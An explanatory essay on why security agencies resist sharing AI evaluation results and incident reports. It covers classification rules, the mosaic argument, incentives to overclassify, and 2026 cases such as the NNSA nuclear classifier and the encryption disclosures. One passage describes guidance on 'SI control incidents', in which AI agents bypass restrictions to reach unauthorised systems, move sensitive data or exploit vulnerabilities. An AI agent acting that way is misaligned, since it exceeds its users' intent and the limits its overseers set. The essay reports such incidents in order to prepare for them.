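# Why security agencies resist shared AI evaluation and reporting systems, and how sharing can be reconciled with secrecy

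## What is shared AI evaluation and reporting infrastructure, and what does classification do to it?

Shared AI evaluation and reporting infrastructure is the set of common tests, databases, channels and rules that governments, AI companies and international bodies use to exchange what they learn about AI models. They mostly exchange capability evaluation results and incident reports. A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, such as how well it finds and exploits software flaws. An incident report describes harm or a near miss involving an AI system and is sent to an authority or a shared database.

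Most of this infrastructure has developed since 2023, under civilian bodies and largely on a voluntary basis. Security agencies (the intelligence, signals, defence and cyber bodies whose work is largely classified) also want the information shared through it, and often want a say in who else receives it. Their main legal means of getting one is classification, an official decision that releasing a piece of information would damage national security.

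### The main bodies

In the United States, the civilian body that tests AI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Biden created it by executive order in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). US agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, such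 as those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It also works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and joint assessments.

The standing channel between the centre and those agencies is the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). The AI Safety Institute set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, who came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. One founding member was the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks.

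Britain's counterpart to CAISSI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, it took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became its coordinator.

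### What there is to share

"Sharing" in this field can mean sharing test results, the tests themselves, incident reports or access to models. A government may share one of these freely and withhold another.

A test result records how a model performed. A typical published example is CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from a Chinese company that had released its weights (the numerical settings that make up the model) for anyone to download. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It also judged the model's overall abilities to be similar to those of GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025, and its hacking abilities to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Readers can learn roughly how strong a model is from such a document without receiving the test questions.

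Test methods, as distinct from test materials, are easy to share. In November 2026 CAISSI opened NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to public comment. It explains how to measure how much AI help improves a person's performance at a task. The international network completed its first guide to good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. That guide covers how to choose benchmarks, which settings make two laboratories' scores comparable, how to draw out a model's full ability, and how to keep logs.

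Evaluators mostly do not share test material, meaning the actual questions, datasets and simulated targets. Even the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which wrote a case for maximum transparency for the network, makes an exception that it calls "selective disclosure". As AISI summarises the argument, evaluators should explain their purpose and method openly but withhold datasets on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with what they have learned about defeating a model's safeguards. Withholding this material helps prevent both misuse and contamination. If test questions leak into a model's training data, a high score may reflect only prior exposure to them. Contamination can affect tests on any subject, so some tests would be kept secret even if security agencies had no interest in AI. A NIST platform for grading models, launched in July, also relies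 on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Unlike evaluations, incident reports describe events that nobody planned. A report may name a victim or describe a weakness that has not been fixed. In October 2026 the NSA, CAISSI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, the civilian cyber agency in the Department of Homeland Security) and others issued guidance on what they call SI control incidents, in which AI agents take significant real-world actions outside the user's intent. The examples in the NSA's announcement (2026) are agents that bypass restrictions to reach unauthorised systems, move sensitive data where it should not go, or find and exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. The guidance contains ten practices for preparing for, containing and reporting such incidents.

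Access to models is arguably the most valuable of the four, because whoever has the model can run their own tests instead of waiting for someone else's results. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before their release. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model can do when it does not refuse. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

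Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) points out that "access" covers several arrangements. An agency might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy inside a government environment, or receive it for security tests of classified networks. An agency that depends on the goodwill of the company or another department can lose that access. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 2026 because of an export control dispute between the company and the administration.

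### How classification works

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an American official to classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify. The information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control. It must fall into one of eight categories, which include intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. An evaluation of a model's hacking ability could easily fit several of the categories, so in practice the decision depends mainly on the official's judgement about damage.

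That judgement also determines the classification level. Information is "Confidential" if its release could be expected to cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. Officials are supposed to leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, and to choose the lower level if they have significant doubt about the level. They may not classify information to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment. If an official cannot set an earlier date for release, the default term is ten years, which can be extended to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. An AI model's maker may replace it within months, so a finding about it would lose most of its use to outsiders before either term ended.

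Under the order, a document can become classified in two ways. Original classification is the initial decision, which only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and specifically authorised officials may make. Derivative classification applies an existing decision to a new document. Anyone who summarises, paraphrases or extracts classified material must carry its marking over, and needs no special authority to do so. One original decision can therefore lead to classified passages in many reports. For example, if an NSA official classifies the score at which a model counts as dangerous, a CAISSI analyst who later writes that a particular model reached that score must mark the passage too, even though the analyst has made no judgement about damage.

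Items that are individually unclassified may be classified together if the collection reveals something new that itself meets the standard for classification. A shared incident database is a compilation, so it can be classified under this rule even when no single entry contains a secret.

To read classified information, a person needs a clearance (an official finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know", meaning that the person requires this particular information for a lawful government function. The engineers who built an AI model may therefore be unable to read a classified finding about a fault in it, even though they are best placed to fix the fault.

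Originator control is the rule that whoever supplied information must approve passing it on. Between American agencies, it applies only if the originator has marked the document as needing prior authorisation. Otherwise, an agency may pass on another agency's classified information without asking, provided that the recipients meet the conditions for access. Sending it to a foreign government or an international organisation of governments requires either the originator's consent or a basis in statute, the classification rules or a direction from the President. The order counts the whole Defense Department as one agency, though separate directives cover intelligence sources and methods (the people, sensors and techniques by which an agency learns things). Because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, its use of this marking in principle restricts the Commerce Department more than it restricts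 the armed services.

Much of what the public never sees is not classified. A company's internal test may be a trade secret, and a government tester may keep quiet about an unreleased model because the developer expects discretion. Controlled unclassified information is a category between classified and merely unpublished material. It consists of information that laws, regulations or government-wide policies protect but that falls outside the classification order. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010) set up a uniform system for handling it.

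The holder of an ordinary unpublished result can usually publish it, subject to contracts and any such controls. A classified result must first be declassified by the official who classified it or by another official with the authority, even if it has already leaked.

### The path of one finding

In an invented case, a company is preparing to release a model when its own staff discover that the model can break into a widely used type of industrial controller. At this point the finding belongs to the company. The classification order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a security agency ordinarily has no power to classify the finding, and the company may warn the controller's manufacturer, publish, or do nothing. Government contractors and grantees are a partial exception. They must protect information they believe needs classifying and send it to the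 responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

It then gives the model to CAISSI, whose evaluators confirm the result, perhaps alongside NSA colleagues from the taskforce. A security agency can now keep this government finding from being shared. An official with the authority can classify it, or the testers may have used classified material, in which case their report inherits the marking. Since June 2026, the second route has become more likely for findings about hacking ability, because Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process in that field. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share such assessments with developers and researchers. The finding might therefore not reach the company that supplied the model.

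Suppose it continues, and CAISSI wants to tell its British partner. The two institutes have jointly tested a model before its release, and NIST lists the exercise among its publications. If the finding is unclassified, CAISSI can generally send it, within the limits of its agreement with the company. If it is classified, CAISSI needs one of the legal bases for foreign release, and if the NSA originated part of the material, it can in many cases withhold consent. US rules also protect what Britain supplies in confidence. They treat it as foreign government information, and the order presumes that its unauthorised disclosure would cause damage. A joint report may carry both countries' restrictions at once.

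Publication is the last step, and an administration can block it without classifying anything. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* presented this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Yet NIST (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, about five weeks later. Whatever officials told CAISI, it did not prevent all publication, though this assessment covered a Chinese model that anyone could already download and test.

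### Information in, information out

Security agencies usually welcome incoming information but resist having it passed on. In August 2026, for example, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," Defense One reported. Under a presidential directive issued that June, intelligence and defence agencies were to seek close partnerships with industry and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.

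The outward half is harder to attribute to the agencies themselves. The reported pause came from administration officials, and the reports do not link those officials to the NSA. The NSA also publishes some material, such as its guidance on handling incidents, though that guidance does not describe actual incidents. Not all critics of the pause want the NSA kept out. In the letter, Senator Ted Budd, who asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible", praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued for openness on competitive grounds, saying that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses against using unsafe Chinese models.

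Two explanations fit what happened in 2026 about equally well. The protective explanation is that agencies withhold information because some findings would help attackers, and because sources stop supplying information when they see it shared too widely. The bureaucratic explanation is that information brings influence, and an agency loses some of both by sharing. These explanations lead to different predictions only where release would do little damage. In those cases, an agency would release the information if the protective explanation is right and withhold it if the bureaucratic one is.

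## What could an AI evaluation reveal that is worth keeping secret?

The damage from publishing an AI evaluation would depend on what it contains. Some tests use weapons secrets. Others reveal flaws in software still in use, show what an agency can do to an enemy's systems, or could show a rival which line of research works. Officials also argue that individually harmless results can reveal a secret when combined.

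### Test questions built from weapons secrets

To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know what would help. Useful questions cover the steps where a would-be builder gets stuck, rather than general facts about fission found in any textbook, and the marking scheme contains the solutions. Publishing both would give a weapons programme a list of its hardest problems and their solutions. Even the questions alone would show which steps experienced designers regard as decisive.

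The American agency with this expertise is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In April 2024 it began testing models made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) made the tests public that November, when NNSA official Wendin Smith called such testing a national security imperative.

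According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. The two organisations then built a classifier, an AI system that separates conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level open to Anthropic's staff, who turned it into the classifier.

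Checking the classifier was harder because the NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. The partners then refined the classifier and repeated the exercise. In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of weapons queries, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

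The test included too few benign prompts to show that false alarms would be rare in real use. If every error was a missed weapons query, an overall error rate of 3.8% and a miss rate of 5.2% imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were benign. A classifier that raises no false alarms on 80 benign prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 4%. Real users hardly ever ask about building nuclear weapons, so even a 1% rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

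The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

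The case shows that an agency can give a company something useful while keeping its weapons knowledge secret. Anthropic also said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers. Anthropic's account gives the classifier's accuracy but leaves out what the NNSA's testers learned about the models' nuclear knowledge.

That omission is harder to defend than the secrecy of the questions. A verdict such as "this model gives a novice little help" contains no weapons data, and companies already publish such conclusions. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, includes its conclusions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The test questions are more sensitive because their marking scheme would let a novice identify a model's correct answers. Critics of secrecy can point out that anyone may already question an open-weight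 model about bombs, but a novice cannot tell which of its answers are correct without such a scheme.

### Flaws that nobody has repaired

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability on targets built for the purpose or on real software. When a model breaks into real software, it reveals a flaw in a product that people use, and anyone who reads the details can exploit the flaw until the maker fixes it. How much an attacker gains depends on how much detail the evaluator releases.

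A hypothetical evaluation has 40 tasks, ten each on websites, phone operating systems, office networks and power-grid controllers. The pass mark is 20. The model completes 26 tasks: nine on websites, seven on phones, eight on office networks and two on grid controllers.

If the evaluator announces only that the model passed, an adversary learns little except that the model is worth renting or stealing. An adversary can learn more from a series of verdicts. Suppose the evaluator fails a model that scores 55 on a public hacking test and passes another that scores 61. Anyone who runs the public test can then estimate the unpublished pass mark. The US government would face this problem if it named its "covered frontier models", the models it has found to exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability under Executive Order 14409.

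An overall score of 26 out of 40, or 65%, also shows how far along a model is. An adversary can track scores from one model to the next and estimate how long its own models will need to catch up, but it still doesn't know where to attack. Defenders likewise know how worried to be but not which systems to repair first.

Attackers and defenders can both use scores by task to decide where to focus. If a model did well at attacking websites but poorly at attacking the power grid, an attacker would use it against websites, and a defender would protect websites first. If a later model completed eight of the ten grid tasks, a rival would learn that the problem had become solvable. The names of the task groups can also be revealing, since a group devoted to one make of satellite terminal would suggest that the agency either fears an attack on that terminal or is considering one.

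A full transcript records every command the model ran, including those that failed. If the target is a real system that hasn't been fixed, the transcript amounts to instructions for attacking it. It also reveals the prompts and tools the evaluators used to draw out the model's full ability, and sharing it spoils the tasks for later tests. But the transcript is also the best evidence that the model really broke in rather than exploiting a mistake in the test.

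Outside experts object to losing that evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic for presenting the withholding of a model as a public service even though this kept experts from checking the company's claims. She noted that Anthropic gave no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rates. The danger of releasing transcripts does not justify these omissions, because Anthropic could have published the comparison and the rates without describing any flaw.

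Defenders have a stronger complaint about secrecy, since they cannot repair a flaw they do not know about. If the flaw is in one product, the evaluator can tell the maker privately and publish the details after the repair. This short delay protects less if the model is open-weight, because attackers can run the model on the same software and find the flaw themselves. Delay works best when the model is unreleased and one company can make the repair.

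### The encryption disclosures of 2026

In 2026, AI companies found a flaw that no single company could repair. Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without any prior contact. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. The two most common systems are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography. Governments and companies were already replacing both with post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand quantum computers.

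VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had been in private talks with AI companies since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

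The secret held for months, then came out over about ten days. On 30 November the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography. The security blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes Chen as warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

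Two days later the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office confirmed that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* noted that the NSA did not say which systems the discoveries affected. Eight technology companies endorsed the faster transition the same day.

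On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. By their account, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the replacement of their own cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

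Anthropic had handled another cryptographic discovery differently. On 30 November it published a new attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, after showing it privately to several cryptographers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that a review group of cryptographers found the attack would need more computation than known attacks on those standards. Unlike the discovery Anthropic withheld, this one endangered nothing in use. The difference fits the protective explanation, though it is evidence more about a company's judgement than about the NSA's.

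### What an agency can do and what it fears

When an agency assesses a model's attack, it reveals something about its own abilities. If NSA testers reported that a model's codebreaking method was no better than existing ones, readers would learn that the NSA had a method at least as good. An alarmed reaction would tell readers that the NSA probably had no such method. Defensive advice has a similar effect, because telling people to stop using an algorithm draws attention to it.

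Within hours of the NSA's December advice, Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software, had inferred from it that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The NSA had asked operators to look out for algorithms missing from its approved lists, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda noted that this left out P-256, a widely used curve with 256-bit keys. The NSA had also listed a second family of 256-bit curves among the algorithms to check, but not RSA. He reasoned that the attack must run on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no great advance in quantum ones.

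Not everyone accepted this reading. In a response collected by int08h, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi pointed out that the NSA had dropped P-256 from its own list a decade earlier, so its absence in 2026 was weak evidence of a new break. But a day after the advisory, the security writer Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" loosely. Breaking a 256-bit curve should take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, and an attack that took 2<sup>100</sup> would count as a break even though hardly anyone would have the computing power to run it.

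Others used the same clues to guess what the NSA had already known. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculated that the agency dropped P-256 in 2015 because it knew of a weakness. A simpler explanation is that the agency may have wanted a wider safety margin for top-secret data. Still, the episode supports the agencies' worry about exposing sources and methods, because a few lines of advice to system owners led outsiders to argue about what the NSA could decrypt.

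The objection is that some of these capabilities depend on everyone else staying vulnerable. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argues that if the NSA knew of the weakness and kept it for its own use, it could have spared the world a rushed and expensive migration by disclosing it. Soghoian also says that people outside the intelligence agencies should have a part in any such decision. The government decides whether to disclose flaws it finds through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but Soghoian considers this process tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics at all. Only people with access to classified information know whether the NSA had anything to disclose. The objection therefore doesn't prove that the agency did anything wrong, but it does show that "this would reveal our capabilities" is an incomplete reason for silence, because the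 decision should also weigh the harm to those who remain exposed.

### Which research path works

A researcher who knows that a problem can be solved, and roughly how, can skip most of the failed attempts. This is probably why Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the dates of their discoveries along with the methods. A rival with slightly weaker models might work out from the dates which generation of model was good enough, and so how soon to expect the same result. VandeHei reported that the companies might break encryption if they used enough computing power. If so, a rival with plenty of computing power would mainly need to know what to use it on.

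Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay within national borders or a handful of laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument with approval and add that American laboratories are not the only ones. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* supports careful disclosure when people need time to prepare, but opposes slowing the research.

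The value of secrecy depends partly on how long a head start it is likely to give. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 put that open-weight model about four months behind American ones in hacking, so a rival could soon reproduce some findings about released models with a model it can download. The lead is longer for unreleased models, and it may differ for other skills, such as mathematics. Even so, this kind of secrecy only delays rivals, so it has to be judged by what defenders do in the meantime.

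In this case most defenders had less time than they thought. The NSA itself warned in December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later, so messages sent over the old systems during the months of silence may one day be readable. Post-quantum methods of agreeing on keys were already widely available, and an earlier warning could have led more organisations to switch them on. It would have helped less with digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because the post-quantum versions were much harder to obtain, according to Valsorda.

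The government could urge people to hurry without revealing the discovery. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the transition, and the threat from quantum computers was reason enough to repeat the message. But when a warning leaves out its reason, the recipients start guessing. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts telling businesses that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that they should still move quickly. NIST (2026), which sets the civilian standards, issued a short statement on 3 December. Soghoian observed that it named no algorithms and that the experts who knew the details had apparently promised to keep them secret. Soghoian feared that panic would push organisations into hasty upgrades that could disable important systems.

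Knodel puts more of the blame on the people who speculated. With Anthropic's lattice papers, waiting a few days for the cryptographers' assessment would have prevented much of the alarm. News that a review group existed was enough to feed the rumours. This is a good argument for a short delay while experts check a result, but a weaker one for keeping quiet from summer to December about a flaw that many organisations will need far longer than that to repair.

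### The mosaic argument

Valsorda's reading of the NSA's advice illustrates what security agencies fear from small disclosures. Each line of the advice was a routine technical instruction, but together the lines pointed to something the agency had declined to name. The claim that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined is called the mosaic argument. American agencies have long used it to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to government records. Senior Circuit Judge Williams recounted in an appeals court opinion that FBI director William Webster published an article in 1982 about "Operation Mosaic", a test concerning seemingly innocuous information released under FOIA.

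David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the argument, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. He traced its development in FOIA cases and its central place in the control of information after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to WNYC Studios' account of the article, Pozen complains that the argument is inherently especially prone to abuse. This is because an official can always suppose that an enemy holds the one missing piece, and neither a judge nor the person requesting the document can prove otherwise.

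Later critics have mostly accepted that mosaics exist but objected to how officials use the idea. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, finds it uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. Charles Davis, a public records specialist whom Defense Media Network interviewed after he published an article in 2011, contends that the idea is so ambiguous that governments can use it to justify withholding many kinds of material.

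The mosaic argument applies unusually well to AI evaluations because they produce many small, comparable results. As the example of the secret pass mark shows, someone can work out an unpublished number from just a few of them. A shared database would make such comparisons easier for adversaries, but also for defenders, who may need results from several laboratories to notice that a new kind of attack has begun to work.

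The December episode gives some idea of how much a mosaic can reveal. Within three days, outsiders had a plausible account of which algorithm was weak. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) described the rumours as sharpening over a couple of weeks. But none of the outsiders had published the attack, and the fragments did not contain it. Some of the most specific information came from Schneier's unnamed source, not from piecing together official documents.

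The American classification order's rule on compilations already sets a reasonable limit on what can be kept secret. An official who applied it to a table of AI test scores would have to say which scores, combined with what other information, reveal which secret. The official could do this in a sentence for a list showing which models fall on either side of a classified threshold, but it is hard to see how they could do it for a single model's overall score on a public test.

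## Why might an agency withhold information whose release would do little harm?

An official may keep a test score classified even when they cannot name a secret it would reveal. Classifying information whose release would do little or no damage is called overclassification, and officials can do it in good faith. Agencies gain from knowing things that others don't, and their staff risk more by releasing too much than too little.

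### Secrecy as a source of power

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic explanation in the early twentieth century. He argued in *Bureaucracy* that politicians, and even absolute monarchs, are amateurs compared with trained officials who know the files, and that officials widen this gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Weber accepted that diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he thought officials carried it far beyond those fields and preferred a "poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament".

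Weber also thought that private businesses knew more about their own field than officials did, because businesses lost money when they made mistakes. AI companies fit this description, so an agency with privileged access to their models gains an advantage over other agencies and Congress.

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that a government rarely acts like one person weighing options. In his bureaucratic politics model, decisions come out of bargaining between officials who run different organisations. Its best-known proposition is that an official's position on an issue depends on the organisation they work for. An intelligence officer worries that sharing a test result might lose a source, while a Commerce official sees a warning that businesses could use. Another of Allison's models explains decisions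 by routine. An office may mark every report "Secret" simply because it always has.

In 1997 the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired, described secrecy as a kind of regulation that governs what people may know rather than what they may do. American agencies have had to publish their ordinary regulations since the 1930s, but the commission pointed out that the public cannot see how far secrecy extends. Moynihan (1997), in *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan*, called it "the ultimate mode of regulation" because citizens don't even know that it applies to them. A business that never received a warning can't complain or sue, as it could over a bad safety rule, because it doesn't know that anything was withheld.

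The commission's members included conservatives such as Senator Jesse Helms, and their report was unanimous. They accepted that some secrecy was necessary but argued that the government would protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls for overhaul of secrecy system*, they proposed that classification should lapse after 10 years unless an agency renewed it, and after 30 years unless the agency could show that release would cause harm. Moynihan and Helms introduced a bill based on the report, but it never became law.

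National Review's *D.C. Confidential* (1998) said Moynihan was bound to win his argument. That is partly a weakness of the argument, because the officials who could best rebut a charge of needless secrecy are often forbidden to discuss the secret.

### Four motives

An agency might withhold such information because its officials fear blame. The Intercept (2015) argued that officials often hide information because an exposed mistake could keep them from being promoted or weaken their office against its rivals. *Secrecy and International Relations* (Gibbs, 1995) cites a 1947 memorandum in the files of the Atomic Energy Commission that instructed staff to classify documents on human radiation experiments if their release might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The same memorandum allowed staff to release radiation research that could help treat disease. An agency that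 had judged an AI model harmless would have a similar reason to hide its assessment if criminals later used the model in a serious attack.

Agencies also want to protect their budgets and missions. If a civilian centre publishes a good test of hacking ability, Congress may ask why it is paying a signals agency to run another. An agency that holds the only good test, and keeps it classified, can argue strongly that it should do all the testing. Budgets and missions were among the stakes when the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed over AI testing in 2026.

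Knowing something others don't gives officials bargaining power, even when no money is involved. An official who has read a classified result can tell the others in a meeting that they would agree if they had seen it, and they have no good reply. Gibbs notes that officials sometimes withhold documents to gain an advantage over another agency, or because of a personal feud. Officials have to justify their positions by the national interest, so the real motive rarely appears in the minutes.

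Finally, secrecy lets an agency avoid outside checking. Contamination or a faulty scoring program can spoil a test of an AI model. Outside researchers are good at finding such errors, but only if they can see the test. Decades ago, civilian cryptographers similarly complained that they could not check the NSA's design criteria because the agency had not published them.

These motives are hard to distinguish from sincere concern, even for the person who has them. Gibbs draws on the sociologist Karl Mannheim's argument that people tend to mistake their own interests for everyone's. An NSA officer who believes that only the NSA can handle a finding safely may be protecting the agency's position without knowing it.

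### Why a careful official says no

Personal incentives can lead an official to withhold a document whose release would benefit the public. In a simple model, let *b* be what the official personally gains by releasing it, *p* the chance that the release causes harm, and *H* the penalty the official would then suffer. An official who considers only these things releases the document if *b* > *pH*. If *B* is the benefit of release to society and *D* is the damage if it causes harm, society gains on average when *B* > *pD*.

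The following numbers are invented for illustration. A test shows that a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software. Publishing a summary would save hospitals $10 million, but there is a 1% chance that it would help an attacker do $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $2 million, so society gains $8 million on average. The official who has to approve the summary would get some thanks and a slightly better annual review, worth $500. If an attack followed, the official could lose a security clearance and the career that depends on it, worth $300,000. The official's expected loss is therefore $3,000, six times the personal gain, so the official withholds the summary.

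The official would agree to publish the summary only if the risk were below *b*/*H*, which is 1 in 600 here. The public would want it published at any risk below *B*/*D*, or 1 in 20. If the risk is between those two figures, the official's interest conflicts with the public's.

Requiring several approvals makes release even less likely. If five offices must all agree, and each independently approves 70% of requests, about 17% are approved by all five.

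The same incentives can produce too much disclosure. When an official has a lot to gain and little chance of being caught, *b* can exceed *pH* even though the expected damage exceeds the benefit. In October 1996 the Washington Times published details of a top-secret CIA report on Russia's control of its nuclear weapons. The details helped critics of President Clinton who wanted a missile defence. Whether or not the leak did damage, it shows that classified information can get out when someone gains from its release.

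The model leaves out officials' concern for the public, and even a little concern can change the decision. In the hospital example, an official who valued each dollar of net public benefit at just four hundredths of a cent would approve the summary. The model is therefore a poor explanation for the suppression of a dramatic finding, unless the official doesn't know who would benefit. It better explains why officials withhold routine documents, where the public benefit is small or spread across many people and nobody is thinking about it.

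### How much is overclassified?

Senior officials have themselves estimated that much classification is unnecessary. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior security official at the Defense Department, told a House subcommittee that about half of classification decisions might be unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Rodney McDaniel, a National Security Council official under President Reagan, thought that only about a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets.

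These figures are impressions. None of the three officials drew a sample, and they didn't use a common definition. Kean had read mainly about one subject, and people may remember absurd cases more easily than sensible ones. The estimates do show that experienced insiders thought the problem was large, but they can't establish whether the share is 50% or 90%, let alone what it is for AI evaluations.

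Better evidence comes from a 2006 audit by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the office at the National Archives that oversees classification. ISOO sampled 1,353 records that agencies had withdrawn from the Archives' open shelves and found that 24% clearly did not meet the standard for classification and another 12% were questionable. The sample was unusual, though, because the public had already had access to these records.

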